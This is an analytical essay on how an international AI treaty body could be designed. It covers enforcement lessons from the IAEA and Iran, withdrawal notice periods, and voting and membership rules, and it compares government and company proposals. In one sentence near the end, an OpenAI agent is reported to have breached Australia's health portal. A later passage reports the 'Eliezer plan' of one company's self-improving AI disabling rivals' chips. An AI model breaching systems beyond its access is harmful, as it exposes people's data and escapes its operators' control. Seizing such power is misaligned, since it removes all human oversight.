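Iran has stayed in the NPT but has kept inspectors out of its most important nuclear sites for well over a year.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 June 2025 | The IAEA Board finds Iran in non-compliance |
| 13 June 2025 | Israel starts bombing Iranian nuclear sites, and the United States soon joins in |
| September 2025 | Earlier UN sanctions on Iran return |
| 20 November 2025 | The Board demands information and access "without delay" |
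| 28 February 2026 | American and Israeli strikes start a second war |
| 9 September 2026 | The Board votes to report Iran to the Security Council |
| 17 September 2026 | Russia and China veto a resolution on monitoring the sanctions |
| 27 October 2026 | The Council discusses Iran |
| 13 November 2026 | The IAEA reports that it can't rule out diversion |

The June 2025 finding concerned Iran's failure to explain uranium traces at undeclared sites, according to *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times. The Board took 454 days to pass the further resolution needed to report Iran to the Security Council. A company could complete five consecutive runs of the imagined 90-day length in that time. Meanwhile, the Board passed milder resolutions, including one in November 2025 that Radio Farda says won 19 votes, with three against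 and 12 abstentions.

The IAEA Board had reported Iran to the Security Council once before, in 2006. Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) recounts that the Council then ordered Iran to halt some of its nuclear work and imposed a series of sanctions when it didn't. Russia and China voted for sanctions that year, but in September 2026 they voted against even the referral, which passed 23 to 3. In Khaleej Times' *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026), Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group called the referral "an exercise in futility".

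Eight days later, Russia and China vetoed an American draft resolution that would have extended the mandate of the experts who monitor the sanctions, according to the Iranian state media report *Russia, China veto US backed anti-Iran resolution at UN Security Council* (Press TV, 2026). The General Assembly debated the veto on 1 October, but the Assembly can't impose sanctions itself (*UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran*, Global Issues, 2026).

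Al-Ahed noted that Russia and China opposed the Security Council's 27 October meeting on Iran but could not block it, because no veto applies to procedural votes. They lost by 11 votes to 2, with two abstentions. *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant IAEA access* (News, 2026) reported that the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, used the meeting to ask publicly for access. An AI body that is refused access could at least count on a similar public hearing.

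The sanctions on Iran had returned in 2025 under an unusual rule that let a single veto restore them. When the Security Council endorsed the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, it let any party to the deal complain of a serious breach. The old sanctions would then return unless the Council voted within 30 days to keep them lifted, and any permanent member could veto that decision. Britain, France and Germany used the rule in August 2025, though Russia and China dispute that their use of it was valid.

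An AI treaty could make chip deliveries or training licences lapse after a complaint unless members voted to continue them. The accused state couldn't then protect itself with a veto. But a rival could make a false complaint to stop a training run, so the treaty would need a quick, independent check of the facts.

### Bombing and inspection

Iran has given several reasons for refusing access. In September its ambassador to the IAEA said the American and Israeli strikes had made safe access "materially impossible". In November Kazem Gharibabadi, the deputy foreign minister, ruled out access to the damaged sites until the war had definitively ended and Iran's conditions were met. He suspected the inspectors wanted to learn how well American weapons had worked, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA* (2026). Two weeks later, Iran's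 nuclear chief said the agency couldn't demand inspections while refusing to condemn the strikes (The Times of Israel's *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes* (2026)).

The IAEA accepts that the attacks created an unprecedented situation. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections* reports that, without access, the agency still cannot conclude that Iran has diverted no nuclear material. The agency doesn't know what happened to 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, enough for about ten weapons if Iran enriched it further.

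Brundage wrote in June 2025, as the bombing of Iran began, that the IAEA had access and credibility and hardly anyone doubted its main findings, but it could not prevent a war. He also described a "last mile" problem, in which inspectors could measure enriched uranium but could not settle whether Iran had decided to build a weapon. The American and Israeli governments apparently disagreed about that. Inspectors of AI companies might likewise find every large data centre and still miss that a developer had switched off a safety feature that was slowing its work.

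The outlook is now worse than Brundage described. The attacks forced the agency to withdraw all its inspectors by the end of June 2025, and it has since regained access only to the Bushehr power plant. The states that used force to stop a nuclear programme therefore lost their best independent source of information about it.

In September, 130 Iranian lawmakers called for withdrawal from the NPT, complaining that international supervision had become a tool for identifying targets (Tehran Times' *130 Iranian lawmakers call for legal process to withdraw from NPT*). Any government would have the same worry about AI inspections, because an inspector's plan of a data centre could also help someone bomb it or break into it.

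A senior lawmaker said in Vestnik Kavkaza's *Iran ready to expedite legislation on NPT withdrawal* on 23 November that Iran's parliament had drafted the bills needed to leave the NPT and would pass them quickly once the leadership decided to leave. Iran would still have to give three months' notice, as Zee News' *Is Iran getting closer to its first nuke?* points out. In the meantime, it can use the threat of leaving to bargain without facing the diplomatic consequences of leaving.

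### Penalties outside the Security Council

An AI body could suspend a violator's membership rights without asking the Security Council. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) did this to Syria in 2021, Wasil notes, but Russia's support for Syria in the Security Council blocked anything stricter. Russia failed to win re-election to the OPCW's Executive Council in 2023. Neither penalty hurts a state much if the organisation mainly inspects its members. Suspension from a licensing body would hurt more, because the state would lose its vote on rivals' training runs.

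Losing access to chips or foreign markets is an even heavier penalty, but an embargo cannot stop a training run on chips the state already has.

An injured state can also retaliate with countermeasures, suspending some of its own obligations to the violator, without using force, until the violator complies again. In a trade dispute, a government can answer an illegal tariff with a tariff of its own. But if China carried out a banned AI training run and the United States responded with another, there would be two dangerous models instead of one, so suspending trade privileges or scientific cooperation would make more sense.

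The draft treaty that Scher and colleagues wrote for MIRI includes stronger measures. Its members would first restrict exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to states outside the agreement. If that failed, or if anyone was found working towards superintelligence, they would use diplomacy, economic sanctions and visa bans. After that they could use "other means at their disposal to disrupt, slow, or impede" the project. The wording is broad enough to cover sabotage, cyberattacks and air strikes.

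Such measures could start a war, especially against a country with nuclear weapons. Scher and colleagues argue more generally that their agreement, despite its risks, is safer than a race to superintelligence. They think a race could also lead to war, because advanced AI may undermine nuclear deterrence and give an advantage to whoever strikes first. They are optimistic that good verification and a visible will to enforce the agreement would be enough to stop rogue states.

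Their case rests largely on the view that even a 10% chance of human extinction is unacceptable. But that estimate concerns the development of superintelligence. It is very weak evidence about the danger of a single run of, say, $2 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, which would break the draft's limit but use less computation than many existing models did. A government would need much better evidence about that particular run to justify bombing a data centre. The threat of bombing isn't credible against the United States or China anyway.

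Scher and colleagues also consider the objection that, because their treaty leaves the chips in place, a state could break out and build superintelligence before others had time to react. Destroying the chips and the factories that make them might extend that time to a decade or more. They chose to keep the chips so that people could go on using existing AI models. This makes the treaty easier to accept, but a state that withdraws would still have everything it needs for a large run.

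### Exit clauses

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, examines how a cap on training computation should end. A state may leave because the treaty has achieved its purpose, or it may leave early. For a treaty that succeeds, Finke distinguishes a relaxation condition, which raises the compute limit by a step, from a termination condition, which ends the agreement permanently. None of the treaties in the survey sets conditions for ending after success, and they mostly deal with states that want to leave early.

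| Treaty | Notice | What has happened |
|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | 3 months | North Korea gave notice in 1993 and announced its exit in 2003 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 3 months | Nobody has left |
| New START (US and Russian nuclear arms) | 3 months | Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty has since expired |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty | 6 months | The United States left in 2002 |
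| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons | 12 months, or longer during a war | Nobody has left |
| Paris Agreement on climate change | 1 year, after the first 3 years | The United States has given notice twice |
| Vienna Convention on the ozone layer | 1 year, after the first 4 years | Nobody has left |
| Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 | 2 years | Japan gave notice in 1934 |

(Finke's appendix gives the NPT's notice period as six months, but Article X requires three.)

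Finke then compares possible conditions for relaxing the cap. A fixed time limit is easy to verify but poorly matched to the danger, since developers can spend the last year preparing to race. Waiting for progress in safety research matches the danger best, but governments would disagree about how much progress is enough. A period without AI incidents is weak evidence of safety, and someone who wanted to keep the cap could stage an incident. The cap could also last until states have set up a joint AI project, but if a particular state had to take part, it could keep the cap in force by staying out.

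The paper recommends a five-year agreement among NATO members and China. In that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the cap, covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the parties still couldn't agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. A state could withdraw early after extraordinary events by giving four months' notice.

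A temporary cap is a sensible way to start a treaty before scientists agree on what would make further training safe. But the deadline gives a lot of power to any government that wants the cap to end, because it could refuse every proposal and then refuse the extension.

Finke includes the withdrawal clause mainly because a country outside the treaty might catch up, and would leave it out if no such country existed. Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state can normally leave a treaty that has no withdrawal clause only if all the other parties agree. Exceptions apply, for example, if the parties meant to allow withdrawal or if circumstances have changed fundamentally. Omitting the clause would make leaving look worse but not much harder. Russia suspended its participation in New START without using that treaty's withdrawal clause.

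### A state that leaves with its cluster

Under a hypothetical treaty that bans training above $10^{25}$ FLOP and has Finke's four-month notice period, a member that gives notice on 1 March 2029 would remain bound until 1 July. It could lawfully use those months to collect data, test code in small runs and train its staff. If it had 100,000 chips, five times the number in the imagined cluster, the run of $6 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP would take about 18 days instead of 90, so the state could have its model by 19 July.

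| Notice period | Earliest lawful finish with 20,000 chips | Earliest lawful finish with 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 6 months after notice | About 3.6 months |
| 4 months | 7 months | About 4.6 months |
| 12 months | 15 months | About 12.6 months |

Other members could give notice on the same day, so the first to leave gets no legal head start, but they would still need the chips to compete. A rival with 20,000 chips would finish on 29 September, 72 days after the first state. The notice period also makes a general collapse more likely, because every government has a reason to leave as soon as one important rival does.

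The other members have much less time to respond if the departing state ignores the notice period. If it expels the inspectors and starts the run on 1 March, it finishes on 19 March, more than three months before it may lawfully begin. The other members would then have 18 days to respond, and a longer notice period would not give them more. By comparison, the IAEA Board took 454 days to report Iran.

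Finke's four-month notice period is based on a scenario in which a country outside the treaty has bought chips and begins to build a data centre. The fastest large project so far took around four months, so a member that gave notice at once would be free to train by the time the other country's data centre was ready. This reasoning doesn't cover a member that leaves with a working cluster.

A treaty could protect the remaining states by requiring a departing state to keep its large clusters under continuous inspection until the notice period ends, and by stopping chip deliveries automatically if it expels the inspectors. Chips that need regular licences would be a stronger safeguard, but only if each licence allowed a small number of operations. In the version described earlier, each licence allows $10^{21}$ operations per chip. This run needs $6 \times 10^{20}$ from each of the 100,000 chips,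 so the state could finish it before any licence ran out.

### Easy exit or a firm promise

A short notice period means that states give up less sovereignty by joining. Governments are also likely to change their minds about AI faster than about most subjects, which makes them warier of a long commitment. Finke's four-month notice period is fairly short. Roughly 70% of the 86 agreements in a sample studied by Koremenos and Nau had longer ones.

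The drawback of a right to withdraw is that no member can count on a rival's restraint for long. With a four-month notice period and a 90-day training run, a government knows only that a rival can't lawfully have a new model until seven months after giving notice. If it expects the rival to leave, it will keep its own data, code and staff ready for a large run. The rival will probably notice and do the same, and both will then be more prepared to leave than when they signed.

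Wasil expects states' compliance to rise and fall, and thinks a treaty need only last until researchers learn how to build advanced AI safely, perhaps 10, 30 or 50 years. This lowers the standard the treaty has to meet, but he also says the United States left the Iran nuclear deal two years after it took effect.

For the United States and China, a short notice period for withdrawal is probably worth accepting. If either would refuse to sign a treaty that requires two years' notice, insisting on it would leave the other members with no promise from that country. The other members would do better to bargain for inspectors who stay until the last day of membership and for penalties that start without a vote. The case for easy exit is much weaker for a country that joins mainly to buy chips. Exporters could reasonably ask it to accept inspection of those chips for as long as they work, even after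 it leaves.

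## Who sits in the body and who decides

A state that can't leave a treaty quickly has to accept how the other members vote. On a licensing board, only governments with seats can vote, and the voting rule determines whether they can stop rivals from blocking their companies' training runs.

### The IAEA's 35 seats

The IAEA's Board of Governors gives the leading states guaranteed seats but no extra votes. Under the IAEA's Statute, the outgoing Board picks the ten members "most advanced in the technology of atomic energy". The Statute also lists eight regions, and the Board adds the most advanced member from each region that has none of the ten. The General Conference, where every member has one vote, elects another 22 under regional quotas. The other 13 members of the current 35-member Board are chosen by the outgoing Board.

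Elected members serve two years and can't run again immediately for the same kind of seat. Designated members serve one year, but the Board can keep choosing the same ones, so the main nuclear powers can keep their seats indefinitely. Elections bring in very different countries, such as Niger, Peru and the Philippines, which were among the winners announced in September 2025 (IAEA, 2025).

The budget needs two-thirds of the votes cast, and most other decisions need a simple majority. No member has a veto, so Russia and China could not block the September 2026 resolution on reporting Iran, which passed 23 to 3. If the Statute required two-thirds of all 35 members, the resolution would have needed 24 votes and failed by one. Under a consensus rule, any of the three opponents could have blocked it alone.

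Governments argued over these seats before the agency existed. *A Long and Tiresome Journey* (Mayhew, 2026) describes the dispute using the agency's archives. The American draft of 1955 had 16 seats: five for the most important contributors of nuclear material and technical help, five for other large producers, and six for elected members. India's delegate warned that domination by a few industrial countries would produce "a colonial situation". Belgium, which then mined uranium in its Congo colony, argued that there would be no agency without the producers. Egypt wanted any country that claimed to be ahead to prove it.

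Egypt's demand would be awkward for an AI body. Britain hosts Google DeepMind's headquarters but has little of the world's computing power, so it would rank high on research and low on chips. Still, a general description of the leading members is better than a list of names, because it lets the Board replace a member that falls behind. The UN Charter, by contrast, names the Security Council's permanent members, and the same five seats have carried a veto since 1945.

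Changing the number of seats is much harder. The IAEA's Board has grown from 23 members to 35, but a 1999 amendment that would enlarge it again is still not in force. In 2016, governments adopted an amendment to enlarge the Council of the aviation agency ICAO from 36 members to 40. It came into force in June 2026, when Ecuador became the 128th state to ratify it, according to CAPA's *ICAO Council to expand from 36 to 40 member states* (2026). VCDNP, the Vienna research centre that published Mayhew's study, counts 12 IAEA members that can't sit on the Board because they belong to no regional group. An AI treaty should settle the number of seats and who is eligible for them at the start, because members may be stuck with these rules for decades.

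### One licence under three voting rules

Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026) reports that, in a sample of 266 international organisations from the period after the Second World War, about 45% decided by majority, 35% by unanimity and 20% by weighted votes. The paper is a self-described rough note that relies partly on conversations with language models, but its main conclusion is plausible: states readily join a body that requires unanimity, but the body then struggles to decide anything.

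Consensus, under which a decision passes if no member objects, is also less equal than it looks. A small state can block a text but may have little say in drafting it. In the World Trade Organization, a few large economies have often negotiated a text among themselves and then presented it to the other members. African ministers refused to accept this in 1999, and the Seattle trade talks collapsed.

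When a decision requires a qualified majority, such as two-thirds or three-quarters, a large enough minority of states can block it. The new High Seas Treaty has 104 parties, 22 of them African, and requires a three-quarters majority for rules on sharing the benefits of marine genetic resources. If every party votes, 27 can block such a rule, so the African parties are five votes short. The 32 African states that haven't joined have no vote, as allAfrica's *African States Must Help Write the Rules At the First BBNJ COP* points out.

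Weighted voting gives some members more votes than others, usually based on how much money they contribute. The United States has about a sixth of the votes in the International Monetary Fund, where major changes need 85% of the vote, so it can block them alone.

Suppose a company asks a 35-member AI board to license the imagined run of $6 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP. Twenty members vote yes, nine vote no and six abstain. If the company is American, the United States votes yes and China votes no. If it is Chinese, the two swap sides. Under the weighted rule, the United States has 75% of the votes and China has 15%, matching their shares of large-scale AI computing, and the other 33 members split the remaining 10% equally.

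| Rule | American company | Chinese company |
|---|---|---|
| Simple majority, one vote each | Approved, 20 to 9 | Approved, 20 to 9 |
| Two-thirds of votes, weighted by computing power | Approved with 82% | Refused with 21% |
| Simple majority, with a veto for the United States and China | Refused | Refused |

With these weights, the United States could approve its own runs against the wishes of all 34 other members. No other government has much reason to join on those terms. The double veto treats the two powers equally, and they might learn to approve each other's runs in exchange, or they might approve none.

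Capping the voting weights would be a reasonable compromise. If the United States and China had 30% each and the other 33 members split the remaining 40% equally, the two powers would need six more members to reach two-thirds. China could still get a licence over American objections, but only if 31 of the other 33 members supported it. The United States would probably still see this as a large concession, given how much of the computing power it has.

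### Four kinds of membership

The voting rule matters only to states and companies that have a seat on the body. The table compares four forms an AI body could take.

| Form | Whom the others can outvote | Who must comply without a vote |
|---|---|---|
| Universal UN agency | Any member without a veto | Members that aren't on the board, and all companies |
| US-led group of willing states | Washington's partners, and Washington only if it accepts equal votes | Foreign developers that sell in members' markets |
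| US-China agreement that others may join | Every later member | Later members, if the two founders keep the decisions to themselves |
| Body run by companies | Any company in the minority | Firms without a board seat whose customers insist on certification |

### A universal agency

*We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action* (Chesterman and Hall 2026), a July article in the Straits Times, calls for an International Artificial Intelligence Agency. Simon Chesterman, a law professor in Singapore, and Wendy Hall, a British computer scientist, both worked with the UN's AI Advisory Body. Their agency would maintain evidence, support common standards for testing and incident reports, and help governments build regulators. It would not "license every model".

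Chesterman and Hall value the UN because every country has a seat there, but they don't want to wait for every country to agree. They propose that a coalition of states, scientists, civil society groups and companies start the work, and they name Britain, France, India, Japan, Singapore and the Gulf states among the governments that could lead it. The United States and China would be indispensable later, but should not be able to hold the process "hostage at the outset". They think the main conflict is between public authority and private companies, not between East and West.

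Starting without the United States and China is a good approach for an agency that tests models and trains regulators. It wouldn't work for licensing, because all other countries together have only about a tenth of the large-scale computing power, so the agency would have few frontier training runs to decide on until at least one of the two joined.

A universal organisation can also give some members more power than others. *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) describes the choice of the next UN Secretary-General as critical for AI governance. The General Assembly appoints the Secretary-General only on the Security Council's recommendation, which any of the five permanent members can veto.

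### China's organisation

China presents its own initiative, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, as an answer to developing countries' demands for a voice. President Xi Jinping said in July 2026 that AI should not be "a solo performance by a single country", according to BRICS Africa Channel. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) says the organization follows the purposes of the UN Charter. Guterres said at its launch that "every nation needs a seat at the table", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

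Any state may apply to join. Brunei, Iran, Sudan, Togo and Vietnam signed on 31 July, two weeks after the first 29 countries, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). All members sit on the Council, which tries to reach consensus. If it can't, it decides by a two-thirds majority of the members present and voting (Magliveras, 2026).

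The quorum is two-thirds of the membership. If the 29 original signatories were the only members, 20 would have to attend and 14 of those could pass a decision, which is fewer than half the members. (Magliveras gives 13, but two-thirds of 20 is 13.3.) The agreement takes effect after three ratifications, so two governments could initially make decisions on behalf of a world organisation.

China has no veto in the rules Magliveras describes, so the other members could outvote it. In practice it would have a lot of influence as the host and the member with by far the strongest AI industry. The organisation may also accept money from companies and other outside donors if the Council approves.

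CEIAS, a Central European institute for Asian studies, suspects that the organisation mostly repackages projects China already runs with individual countries. It also says that China's version of AI governance is largely about sharing AI capabilities with states that lack them. Those states may reasonably care more about getting these capabilities than about voting on other people's training runs. The agreement covers only civilian AI, and none of the functions Magliveras lists would let members stop a training run in China or elsewhere.

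### The American position and a US-led group

In February 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, told an AI summit in New Delhi that the administration totally rejected global governance of AI. Trump's later dismissal of AI warnings as a hoax reflected a similar attitude. Bessent's talks with China are consistent with Kratsios's position, because the administration accepts talks with China but not a body that could outvote the United States.

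AI companies have tried to design a body that an American government might still accept. In May, OpenAI supported a global body led by the United States with China as a member, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI floats idea of global AI watchdog* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg report. The body would develop safety benchmarks, share information on risks and coordinate policy. The report gives no voting rule. If most members were American allies and each had one vote, China could make the same complaint Gromyko made about the Baruch Plan in 1946, when the United States could count on a majority.

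In June and July, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic each published a plan of their own. All three want outsiders to test frontier models before release, and all want the United States in charge, as Constantin (2026), in *AI’s biggest rivals converge on AI regulation*, reports. They disagree about how much power the American government should have:

- **Sam Altman** of OpenAI proposed a US-led international forum of governments and independent technical experts. Chesterman and Hall complained that he left out the UN.
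- **Demis Hassabis** of Google DeepMind proposed a standards body that Washington would back and the AI companies would fund. It would be modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which supervises American stockbrokers.
- **Dario Amodei** of Anthropic wanted a federal agency with legal power to block unsafe models, similar to the American aviation regulator.

Companies would at first voluntarily submit their models to Hassabis's proposed body, up to 30 days before release. Later, models would have to pass its tests before anyone could sell them in the United States, "no matter their country of origin". Start-ups and universities would be exempt. TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* points out that Hassabis doesn't explain how the body would make Chinese developers submit their models. Chinese companies could ignore it if they didn't sell in the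 United States. French companies selling there would have to follow its rules, even though France would have no vote on them.

As these reports describe them, none of the three plans gives foreign governments a vote on an American training run. The plans mostly concern the release of a model, which happens after the training run has ended.

The United States has previously shared control over a technology it dominated. Intelsat, an international satellite organisation founded in 1964, weighted votes by use. According to Forethought, important decisions at first needed the American votes plus another 12.5%, which required some European support. After 60 days the extra share dropped to 8.5%, which could be reached without Europe. An AI body with a similar rule could let Washington refuse any licence but require the support of two or three partners to approve an American run. Washington accepted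 this for satellites because it wanted the legitimacy of an international organisation, but it has shown little sign of wanting that for AI.

### An agreement between two powers

The United States and China could instead agree on rules between themselves and invite others to sign. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain did this with the 1963 treaty against nuclear tests in the atmosphere, and more than 100 other states joined. An amendment needs a majority of all members, including all three founders. In January 1991 other members called a conference to extend the ban to underground tests, but the United States and Britain opposed the change and it failed.

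A great advantage of this form for AI is that two signatures would cover about 90% of large-scale computing power. Later members would have to accept the limits the founders had set. A country that never expected to train a frontier model would give up little and gain some protection from an uncontrolled race. The deal is worse for France or Japan, which have their own developers. Under the MIRI draft, for example, either the American or the Chinese inspectors could refuse a French training run.

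Later members could ask for equal votes on everything except the founders' own runs. They could also insist that both founders must object before the body can refuse a licence to another member's company.

### A body run by companies

Hassabis's plan needed support from Washington, but a draft executive order failed to win enough backing inside the administration. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic now plan a private version without government oversight, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, according to a report by The Information relayed in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). OpenAI had confirmed on 15 September that the three were working together on a self-regulatory body (AFP, in Digital Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026).

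The Authority would write standards for testing models and reporting incidents, and would certify outside auditors. Its founders hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. In October the three companies still disagreed on key questions, according to the Russian business site Inc. The reports named here mention no launch since then.

Nobody has published what the Authority could do to a company that broke its rules. FINRA is powerful because American law requires most brokers to belong to it, so expulsion puts a firm out of business. A federal agency also supervises FINRA. An AI developer that disagreed with the Authority could leave, unless customers or insurers insisted on certification.

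The other obvious worry is that the founders, three of the market leaders, would write the rules for everyone else. Meta and Nvidia oppose the Authority because they think it would protect the founders from smaller competitors, according to Infobae's *Sam Altman advierte que la carrera por la IA podría terminar* (2026). Both have an interest in opposing it, since Meta competes with the founders and Nvidia wants as many chip buyers as possible, but they could still be right.

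Hassabis wanted independent experts to hold most of the seats on his proposed board. If such a board had six independent experts, three company representatives, one official and one advocate for open-source software, the companies could win any vote with the support of three experts. If the companies also chose the experts, the independent majority would offer rivals very little protection. Having an outside body appoint the experts and making votes public would protect rivals more than adding another independent seat or two.

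Altman himself apparently prefers a body of governments. In mid-October, according to press accounts of another report by The Information, he described three possible paths to OpenAI's staff:

- an IAEA-style agency, as OpenAI proposed in 2023, which would audit the most powerful systems before release
- the "Demis plan", in which the leading laboratories would merge or work under one organisation like CERN, the European physics laboratory, and supply models to participating countries
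- the "Eliezer plan", in which one company builds an AI that improves itself and becomes powerful enough to "melt everyone else's GPUs", meaning their AI chips

Altman named the last path after Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, the institute whose draft treaty is meant to prevent such an outcome. *Sam Altman outlines 3 AI endgames, including one company dominating all rivals*, in The News International, reported that he called this path terrible and seemed to favour the international agency. He also told staff that OpenAI must not lose ground to competitors. The company plans to decide within a year which path to support, according to Infobae. These are second-hand accounts of a private meeting, so they are weaker evidence of OpenAI's policy than what it has published.

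### Who has a claim to a vote

States without frontier developers argue that they bear risks they can't influence. Australia, for example, had no say in how OpenAI trained or tested the agent that breached its health portal. On 10 November the government announced mandatory rules for frontier AI companies operating in the country, including independent evaluation and rapid incident reports, according to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026). Companies have a strong reason to comply because Australia is a rich market. A small, poor country can't count on them to comply with its own law, so it has more need of a vote in an international body.

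The leading states can reply that they would be giving up an advantage to countries that contribute almost nothing. In an assembly with one vote for each UN member, the United States and China would together have 2 of 193 votes, about 1%, despite their huge share of the computing power. Other members could vote to restrict runs without losing anything themselves, perhaps to give their own industries time to catch up or to bargain for access to models.

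States that fund the body, or host most of what it regulates, have a good claim to extra votes on its budget and on who sees trade secrets, but a much weaker claim to decide alone how much danger everyone else must accept. A treaty could therefore give the leading states guaranteed seats and require a two-thirds vote to refuse a licence, while letting any ten members demand a second review of a training run they consider dangerous.

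Guaranteed seats may not be enough to bring in the United States. The 1994 agreement on seabed mining guaranteed a Council seat to the country with the largest economy, in effect the United States, but the Senate still hasn't approved the Law of the Sea Convention. Forethought suggests that the lack of weighted voting kept the United States out. That probably overstates the voting rule's effect, since many senators objected to any international authority over the seabed.
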